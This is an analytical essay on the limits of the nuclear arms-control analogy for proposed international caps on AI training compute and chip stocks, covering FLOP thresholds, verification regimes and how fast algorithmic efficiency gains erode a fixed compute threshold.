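# Copyable Weights, Faint Training Signatures and Interchangeable Chips as Limits of the Nuclear Analogy for AI

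## Nuclear test bans, arsenal ceilings and the proposed limits on AI

Since 1963 the nuclear powers have limited their weapons through two kinds of agreement. Test bans restrict the explosions countries use to try out their designs, while arsenal ceilings restrict how many weapons, or missiles and bombers to carry them, a country may keep. Several proposals for international limits on advanced AI follow the same pattern. They would forbid the largest computations used to produce new AI models and restrict the specialised chips that perform them. Drafters turn to the nuclear record because rivals who deeply distrusted each other accepted such limits on several occasions and checked one another's compliance. But much of that checking was possible because of physical properties of bombs and missiles that computation does not share.

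### Training runs, weights and the arithmetic of chips

An AI model of the kind behind current chatbots and coding agents consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine what output the model gives for any input. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The weights start as random values. During a training run, a computer processes an enormous body of text and other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs come close to what the developers want. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file has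 the model.

Inference is running a finished model to get outputs, as when a customer asks a chatbot a question or a laboratory uses its own model internally to write code. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. Post-training is further training of an existing model, which does change the weights. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. Those attempts are themselves inference, so a long run of reinforcement learning includes a good deal of both inference and training, and the two are harder to separate in practice than in theory.

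Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, while the speed of a chip is the FLOP it performs per second. The two are easy to confuse, particularly because some writers abbreviate FLOP per second to FLOPS. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) use the total as a proxy for what a model may be able to do, and the rate to indicate what a cluster of chips could train.

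The usual unit for comparing stocks of AI hardware is the H100-equivalent. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022, and it performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. The size of a mixed collection of chips is the number of H100s that would have the same combined speed. The unit ignores memory and the links between chips, which also matter in a large training run, though less than raw speed does.

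One formula ties these quantities together:

time = required FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, an H100 with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second delivers 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds). A run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore needs around 320 H100s for 90 days, or twice as many for 45.

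The 40% is only a working assumption. Scher and colleagues assume 50% when they estimate what training runs cost. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says 16 H100s would complete 10²⁴ FLOP in 730 days, which assumes the chips run at full speed throughout; at 40% the same run would take about five years. The answer also depends on the number format, since an H100 works roughly twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A limit on FLOP per second therefore has to specify the format, or the parties will disagree by a factor of two even if no one has cheated.

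### Limits on tests and limits on stocks

A nuclear test happens at one place and one moment, and a treaty can forbid it outright or above a certain size. The first test ban, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, bound the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to stop testing in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests because the parties could not agree on the inspections needed to police them, and testing moved underground. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they would respect the cap, but the treaty came into force only in 1990, after they had agreed how to measure the size of each other's explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions of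 any size, anywhere. It has not entered into force because some of the countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Its worldwide network of sensors is nevertheless operating, and it detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

Arsenal ceilings limit a stock of weapons, which persists and has to be counted. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first in 1972, an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles roughly where it stood. It counted launchers because a satellite could photograph a silo or a submarine under construction but could not show how many warheads sat on a missile. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 of them and admitted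 each other's inspectors, but the United States left the treaty in 2019. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads, under agreed counting rules, on at most 1,600 missiles and bombers. Its 2010 successor, New START, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads. New START expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it. According to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the two main obstacles to extending the treaty were Russia's war in Ukraine and American worry that the US arsenal might not be enough against China's growing one.

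### Run caps and chip ceilings

A run cap limits the size of any single training run and is the counterpart of a test ban. It most closely resembles the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, since it forbids only runs above a set size. A chip ceiling limits the stock of AI chips that a party may hold or gather in one place, much as SALT limited launchers. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between "FLOP caps" on total operations and "hardware caps" on capacity. Together, the two limits determine how long a violation would take, because the run cap sets the FLOP a run must exceed and the chip ceiling limits the chips available to reach it.

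Any cap on training runs needs a compute threshold, the total FLOP above which an agreement prohibits a run or requires a party to declare it. MIRI concedes that a limit on capabilities would be better in principle, but nobody can tell what a model can do until it has been trained, and by then the weights exist. A developer can estimate total FLOP before the run begins, but it is only loosely related to danger, because better data and methods can let a smaller run produce a more capable model than a larger one. MIRI also says that nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would take.

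Unsurprisingly, the proposed figures differ. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements and finds thresholds in four, which the table compares. The last column uses the formula, at 40% utilisation, to calculate how many H100s it would take to reach the prohibited size in 90 days.

| Proposal | Prohibits runs above | Requires a report, licence or monitoring above | Limit on speed | H100s needed for a prohibited run in 90 days |
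|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure | about 3,200 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP | more than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities | about 320; about 32 for post-training |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second; licence from 10¹⁷ | about 320,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second; report from 10¹⁸ | about 320,000 |

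The highest proposed prohibition threshold is a thousand times the lowest, and the gap reflects different aims as much as different guesses. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence well short of any danger. Their threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is a little below the training compute of two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI estimates that a run at the threshold would cost around a million dollars. It defends the low figure by comparison with a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is, and who ought to brake. People could keep using models that predate the agreement, including those trained with more compute than the threshold, and could post-train them with up to 10²³ FLOP. A lower limit for post-training makes sense because an old model retains the benefit of its earlier training.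 Monitoring would start at 10²² FLOP, which three or four H100s could pass in 90 days.

At the other end of the range, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which was more than any developer had used to train a system when the proposal appeared. The limit counts all the computation that goes into a model's output, including the computation used to run the model, so it is somewhat broader than a cap on training runs alone. Aguirre intends it as a backstop against runaway superintelligence and accepts that such a limit, unless quite low, would probably not prevent human-level systems powerful enough to do serious harm.

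Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example, drawn from regulatory proposals, of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, so the figure is less firm than it looks in a table. Koopmanschap and Barten class the ceiling as a strict prohibition. Raymond Koopmanschap helped write both papers, so the stricter reading presumably matches what the group had in mind.

The speed limits are harder to compare because they restrict different things. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equal to 100,000 H100s at full speed, applies to how fast a model may run while it produces outputs, and does not restrict how many chips a company may own. Miotti and colleagues wrote their plan, *A Narrow Path*, for the campaign group ControlAI, and ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) set out the licences that a national regulator would issue. Developers would need a licence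 to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and cloud providers and data centres would need another to operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s. The plan sets its outright prohibition at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or 10,000 H100s. If that applies to a whole data centre, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP there would take about eight years at 40% utilisation, so the speed limit would constrain developers long before the cap on training runs did. Scher and colleagues come closest to proposing a ceiling on chips themselves. As part of a wider control regime for chips, they would require any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility.

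The proposed limits on AI would differ from nuclear limits in three physical respects, whatever numbers negotiators chose. A training run produces a file that anyone who obtains it can copy exactly and send across a border, whereas a nuclear test destroys the device. Training also gives off no distinctive signal at a distance, unlike an underground explosion, which seismometers can detect from other continents. The chips that carry out a prohibited run can be used the next day to answer ordinary users' questions, while a nuclear missile has no civilian use.

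Proposals to limit AI have recently moved from research papers into politics. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for AI capabilities to grow more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a critical essay on whether the industry should police itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. Also in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on superintelligence by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*,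 observed that neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement, and declined to call them arms control. On 19 November Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Neither government has published terms for verifying the guardrails.

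## Testing whether a nuclear precedent carries over

Nuclear treaties contain plenty of clauses that a drafter of AI limits might want to reuse, such as caps, counting rules and inspection rights. Where a clause worked, it usually did so because of something physical about bombs, missiles or uranium. Whether AI has the same property is a separate question for each clause, and answering it takes four steps:

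1. Name the provision. It should be a particular clause of a particular treaty, since "arms control" is too vague to test.
2. Name the physical fact that made it work.
3. Ask whether training runs, chips or weights share that fact.
4. If they do not, ask what could do the same job, and what the parties would have to accept in exchange.

The fourth step exists because negotiators have filled such gaps before. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion, to help settle how such measurements should be made under the two countries' 1974 cap on underground tests.

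### The ban on atmospheric tests as an example

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 included no inspection rights, so each government relied on its own instruments. This worked because an open-air nuclear explosion produces a flash that satellites can detect and radioactive particles that the wind carries across borders.

Even so, analysts had to interpret the evidence. American aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the first Soviet test in August 1949, as Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment recounts in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Analysts kept disagreeing about whether the particles came from a weapon or an accident, and President Truman seems to have doubted for years that the Soviet Union had the bomb. By 1963 both sides had conducted hundreds of atmospheric tests and knew much better what to look for.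 Governments also had a reason to want the ban, because fallout landed on their own people.

Unlike a nuclear test, a training run produces no flash or fallout and does not harm neighbouring countries. Any danger from the model comes later, from what people do with it or from what it does itself. So a ban that each party can verify from its own territory does not carry over to AI.

In place of fallout, parties could rely on declarations, inspectors and monitoring equipment in data centres. But all of these require access to the other side's territory, the issue that kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year in early 1963, and Moscow would accept no more than three. Negotiators of a cap on training runs would therefore have to start with access, the problem that the 1963 negotiators gave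 up on.

One part of the treaty does carry over to AI. The negotiators banned only the explosions they could detect, and a drafter can likewise set a threshold no lower than the smallest training run that monitoring would reliably find. The known drawback is that AI developers would probably do as much as they can just below the threshold, just as nuclear testing moved underground after 1963.

### Three nuclear regimes

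People who argue about "the nuclear analogy" often mean different agreements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) divides these agreements into three groups, which the table compares. The record in the last column is based on Baker's account.

| Regime | What it restricts | How the parties check | Physical fact that makes checking possible | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
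| Safeguards on civilian material | Diversion of uranium and plutonium to weapons | States declare their material; inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure it | Weapon-usable material is rare, hard to produce and radioactive | No known major failure under the strongest rules; under weaker ones, inspectors repeatedly missed secret facilities |
| Test bans | Nuclear explosions | About 300 sensor stations listen for blasts and sample the air | Explosions send out waves and scatter particles | No clear violations |
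| Arsenal treaties | Missiles, bombers and deployed warheads | Satellites, declarations and, in later treaties, inspections | Launchers are large and have no civilian use | The parties mostly complied |

Safeguards concern a state's civilian industry, whereas the other two regimes concern what rival states do with their weapons. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) observe that writers on AI tend to move freely between the two kinds of verification.

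An argument about one nuclear regime may not apply to another. United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres's proposal for an AI equivalent of the IAEA took safeguards as its model. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported it alongside Sam Altman's suggestion of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, which refers to the American agency that regulates nuclear power plants. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* criticizes the IAEA model. Even if its argument is entirely correct, it may not settle whether a run cap can work like a test ban.

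A single AI proposal can also draw on more than one nuclear regime. A ceiling on chips takes the form of an arsenal treaty such as SALT, but its drafters could not simply reuse SALT's method of checking, which used satellites to look for objects that only armed forces own. AI chips do ordinary work in commercial data centres, so the parties would have to count them in something like the way the IAEA counts uranium.

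### What researchers have used the analogy for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, and followed up their reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation for AI, or only proposed applying existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

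She sorts the works into four problem areas:

- **The early years of a powerful technology.** Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, describes how Soviet spies obtained its secrets. Ord concludes that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they reach powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind them however tight the security.
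- **International security and strategy.** Hendrycks and colleagues rework mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to attack the facilities it would require.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Many of these works discuss an IAEA for AI, and most of them stress how poorly the original would fit.
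- **Domestic safety regulation.** Researchers look to the rules for nuclear power, along with those for aviation and medicines. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic.

Her main finding is that the analogy can be useful even if AI and nuclear technology are not closely alike. Concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and stability, help analysts say precisely how the two situations differ. Nuclear history also offers warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American scheme for international control of atomic energy, because it looked like a way to make the American lead permanent. A proposal that locked in one country's lead in AI would likely meet a similar reception. Ambitious AI proposals are also easier to discuss because serious people once proposed handing the bomb to an international body.

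This seems right, though Hatz's selection of works favoured this conclusion. Someone who thinks the comparison is worthless is unlikely to write a study drawing lessons from it, and Hatz excluded writers who debated the analogy without working through a nuclear case. She does answer several such critics in her introduction. She also repeats a warning from the literature itself that nuclear history happened once and nobody can rerun it to see which decisions mattered.

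None of these uses gives someone drafting a treaty a clause. For a nuclear clause to carry over to AI, the two technologies need to be similar only in the one respect the clause relied on. Long lists of differences between AI and nuclear weapons, which are common in this literature, therefore settle less than they seem to. A missile and a data centre differ in almost every way, but both are hard to move quickly, so a clause that depends only on that might work for both.

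### Baker's case for transfer

Baker makes the most developed argument that nuclear verification can serve as a model for AI. He restricts it to rules on training AI models with thousands of specialised chips, checked partly through mechanisms built into the chips. He assesses how serious each obstacle that nuclear negotiators faced would be for AI, then looks for a nuclear regime that faced at least as much difficulty and was still accepted and worked.

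Secrecy is one of these obstacles. AI companies would worry that inspectors might steal code or data, or open the way to sabotage. Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He also roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no more than states accept for nuclear safeguards, as long as the rules cover only heavy computation in data centres and cannot be evaded by using ordinary chips.

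He is not especially worried that AI inspections have no precedent, because all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards began with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a country. The superpowers tried out inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to the more important long-range missiles.

He concludes that AI verification could become about as difficult as problems that nuclear arms control managed, but only if researchers and governments prepare first. Researchers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without revealing the owner's secrets. Governments would have to set up a first, incomplete inspection system, with legal powers they could extend quickly once they had the political will.

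Baker's claim is still conditional, because progress since 2023 has been uneven. Panda and McKeon wrote in September 2026 that many people were doing good technical work on AI verification, but they expected the main obstacles to be political. Governments have hardly started on the second preparation. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026 noted that no international mechanisms for governing AI existed. The US–Chinese incident channel is perhaps the nearest thing to a start, but it includes no verification.

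Baker's argument also has weaknesses. He compares each obstacle with whichever nuclear regime overcame it, which does not show that any one regime overcame all of them. He also concedes that states are probably less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while they treat AI security as a fairly low priority. Finally, he reports no *known* major failures, but a violation that nobody detected would not appear in the record.

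Starting with weak inspections and improving them later is also riskier for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Governments greatly strengthened nuclear safeguards after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. There was still time to correct the failure because inspectors could dismantle the Iraqi programme after the 1991 Gulf War. If a developer secretly completed a prohibited training run while AI inspections were weak, later inspectors could close the data centre, but copies of the weights might be anywhere.

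### Which borrowings the objections defeat

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) examines how nuclear comparisons steer American policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the current AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons finds the comparison helpful in one respect, because it draws attention to how much responsibility rests on single individuals. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies decide more or less alone whether to release a powerful model. But she notes that the harm from a release comes later and indirectly, when other people misuse the model.

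Her argument counts against racing programmes and the slogans used to promote them. It has little bearing on test bans and missile counts, because neither depended on who could order a launch. But it does expose a gap in caps on training runs, which don't restrict how people use a model whose training complied with the cap.

In a 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which Gibbons quotes, Panda and Christopher David LaRoche make the related argument that nothing in nuclear history is comparable to publicly releasing a general capability that people can use and improve. This defeats any clause that treats a finished model like a warhead. Under START, inspectors could confirm that the other side had destroyed a missile and know that it had one fewer, but watching someone delete a file of weights does not show whether copies remain. The objection does not defeat a cap on training runs, which applies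 before there is anything to release, or a ceiling on chips, which cannot be copied the way files can.

In the podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) also argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. This is mostly a claim about what should come first, and it is sound. Governments owned the missiles they agreed to limit, but private companies own most advanced AI chips, so a government that agrees to a ceiling on chips needs domestic law that binds those companies. Nuclear safeguards are a somewhat encouraging precedent, because they have long covered commercial power stations as well as state facilities.

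The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rests on a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Panda writes in a roundtable paper that a similar bargain between countries with advanced AI systems and countries without them would be hard to reach. So for some provisions, the second step of the test has to identify the bargain as well as the physical fact. A worldwide chip ceiling would need to offer something to countries with few chips, whereas an agreement between the United States and China could probably do without that. Arsenal treaties raise a different difficulty because they were agreements between two superpowers, and Perry World House doubts that governments can rebuild that approach now that there are three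 nuclear "peers".

The broadest attack comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. They see AI as a general-purpose capability, and the contest over it as industrial competition for chips, factories, talent and energy. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, they observe, with no change in inventory for an inspector to find. They conclude that neither computing time, nor weights, nor engineers and electricity are open to inspections or ceilings. (A note at the end explains that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, with the authors editing.)

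Being general-purpose doesn't by itself prevent a technology from being inspected, since the IAEA has spent decades inspecting material that also fuels power stations. But its inspectors look for missing material, and a chip that switches from answering customers' questions to a prohibited training run stays in its rack. Dodge and Hochberg's objection therefore holds against any clause that infers what chips are doing from how many there are. They are also right that nobody can count a capability. Neither point rules out a limit on the number of chips, which are physical objects that a few companies make.

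Dodge and Hochberg's own alternative also requires officials to know where chips go. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, the tools for making them, and access to such chips through cloud services. They acknowledge gaps in current enforcement, citing a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents that found at least eleven organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. A government can track what leaves its own suppliers more easily than it can count what a rival already has. This makes a chip ceiling harder to check than an export ban, but it doesn't show that ceilings are impossible.

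Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat, and they cite what they call the extremely poor Soviet and Russian record of complying with arms control treaties. Baker says both sides are widely considered to have mostly complied, and that verification caught the few known attempts at serious violations. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. It spent the next five years trying to make Russia give up the missile, then left the treaty. For Baker's purposes that is a success because the violation came to light, but Russia kept the missile, which is the kind of outcome Dodge and Hochberg fear. An AI treaty with perfect monitoring could fail in the same way unless its parties had agreed beforehand how to respond to a violation.

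## How fast a fixed compute threshold loses its meaning

A kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, about 4.2 × 10¹² joules, so the 150-kiloton cap in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty allowed an explosion of the same energy in 1990 as in 1974. A cap on training runs also needs a number, and 10²⁶ FLOP is a familiar candidate. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report runs above it, and California's AI safety law also uses it. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that to train.

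A FLOP, like a kiloton, is a fixed unit, but developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, with its gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025. The two took about the same amount of compute to train, so a compute threshold would have treated them almost identically, yet the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

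### Kilotons also became more useful

The contrast with nuclear testing is less clean than it looks, because the military value of a kiloton rose as well. To destroy a missile in a reinforced silo, a warhead has to land close enough for the blast to crush the silo. The distance at which the blast is still strong enough grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area it covers grows with yield^(2/3). Analysts describe accuracy by the miss distance, the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land. The area over which the warheads scatter grows with the square of that distance. Dividing one area by the other gives the standard measure:

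power against hardened targets = yield^(2/3) ÷ (miss distance)²

Halving the miss distance multiplies the result by four. Achieving the same gain by increasing the yield takes eight times the yield, because 8^(2/3) = 4. If the blast is lethal out to exactly the miss distance, one warhead has a 50% chance of destroying a silo. Halving the miss distance raises that chance to about 94%.

American missiles followed this path. The Titan II of 1963 carried a nine-megaton warhead and, in round numbers, missed by about a kilometre. The Peacekeeper of 1986 carried warheads of about 300 kilotons and missed by about 100 metres. By the formula, each Peacekeeper warhead was about ten times as effective against a silo, with a thirtieth of the yield. (Both sides also reinforced their silos, which offset part of the gain.)

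So the 150-kiloton cap still limited the same explosive power, but that limit became less militarily significant. The United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it, but most seismologists who studied the records thought both sides had complied. Much of the dispute arose because estimates of an explosion's power from its seismic waves were uncertain by about a factor of two.

The change was much slower for nuclear weapons, though. A tenfold improvement in accuracy cuts the yield needed to destroy a given silo by a factor of a thousand. Over the 23 years between the two missiles, that averages about 1.35-fold a year. The main estimates of the annual rate for AI training are several times higher, so a compute threshold could drift more in one year than the full margin of error that the superpowers argued about.

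The 150-kiloton limit lost meaning as engineers made missiles more accurate by building better guidance systems and testing them in flight. The test ban covered neither activity. A negotiator worried about accuracy could have sought a separate limit on missile flight tests without changing the 150-kiloton one. In AI, much of the improvement goes into the training run itself, which the cap is supposed to limit. That improvement consists largely of better methods and data, which are much harder to restrict than missile flights.

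### How researchers measure the drift

Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by how quickly the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a result that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP one year takes 3 × 10²⁵ the next. The term is slightly misleading because the measure also includes gains from better training data. Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of the improvement.

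The simplest method is to choose a capability level, find the models that set successive records for reaching it with the least compute, and fit a line through them. The usual alternative is a statistical model that relates capability to compute and date across many AI models. Data is scarce for both methods because companies often do not publish their training compute, and because benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) rarely stay hard enough to be useful for more than a year or two.

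For some time, the standard estimate was that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Their method assumed that all developers had equally good techniques at any given date, which Ho himself now calls clearly false. The study also left out everything that happens after pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its estimate describes the decade before 2023 reasonably well but is a poor guide to a treaty signed now. Policy documents still rely on work from that time. The *International AI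 Safety Report 2026*, for example, cites a 2024 study for gains of two- to sixfold a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They first used 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. Then they looked at three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each generation Meta had used the same methods at several sizes, so the differences showed how much capability extra compute buys when nothing else changes. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. Among the most capable models, meanwhile, the capability available at a given level of compute rose by 0.297 points a year. Dividing the yearly gain by the value of compute gives the efficiency improvement:

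annual reduction in compute = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The answer depends heavily on the 0.168. LLaMA 2 alone would give a fourfold improvement a year, and LLaMA 3.1 alone would give a twentyfold improvement. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, gives a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He fitted lines through the models trained with the least compute at each capability level between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by his own judgement. He forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

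Scher measured catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Catch-up can be quick because later developers know that the result is possible and can train on text that the earlier, larger model wrote. The rate matters for drafting a cap because a permitted run could reproduce a capability that used to need a prohibited one. But the rate probably applies best to capabilities that exist when the treaty takes effect, because if the cap works, nobody trains larger models afterwards for the small ones to learn from.

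A reader objected online that Scher's results depended on two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16. The reader withdrew that claim but still thought the method unreliable, partly because newer models may be better tuned to the tests. Still, the two largely agreed about the near future. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The reader expected a model with about the same score to need only 3 × 10²³ FLOP a year later, nearly 13 times less.

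After reviewing the estimates, Ho put his best guess at tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and added that this guess could easily change. Recent data gives some reason to doubt that old trends still apply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures OpenAI had published on how badly 13 of its models predicted a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The error has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Some of that acceleration could come from larger training runs rather than better methods, so it is not an estimate of efficiency gains. But it suggests that a treaty schedule based on the years before 2026 could be out of date before the treaty is signed.

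### Large runs have gained more than small ones

All these estimates apply a single efficiency figure to training runs of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and measuring how much compute each innovation saved. The earlier threefold rate implies a total saving of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In small runs, the innovations they tested saved less than tenfold combined, and the total stayed under a hundredfold even after they added others from the literature.

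Much of the missing gain seems to come from innovations that help larger training runs more. The most important was the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the largest typical runs of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, the advantage grew to several hundredfold. They could then account for a total saving of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving might be only 20-fold over the whole period, less than the improvement in hardware.

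Epoch AI points out that these are bold extrapolations, reaching about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data improvements experimentally, and they covered innovations only up to 2023, before reasoning models arrived. Still, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* also arrives at a low figure, about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed.

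"Small" here means much smaller than any proposed threshold, so it doesn't follow that runs below a cap will hardly improve. Even the lowest proposed figure, the 10²² FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring, is about as large as the biggest runs in the extrapolation. If large runs gain more, a permitted run just below 10²⁶ FLOP is in the range where gains have been fastest.

The finding matters more for what happens once a cap stops runs from growing. Some past efficiency gains came from using a known method in a bigger run, and a cap would end those. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) shows how to separate them, using invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, the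 efficiency gain appears to be a little over threefold. But if the 2025 methods would need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match what the 2026 methods achieve with 10²⁵, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

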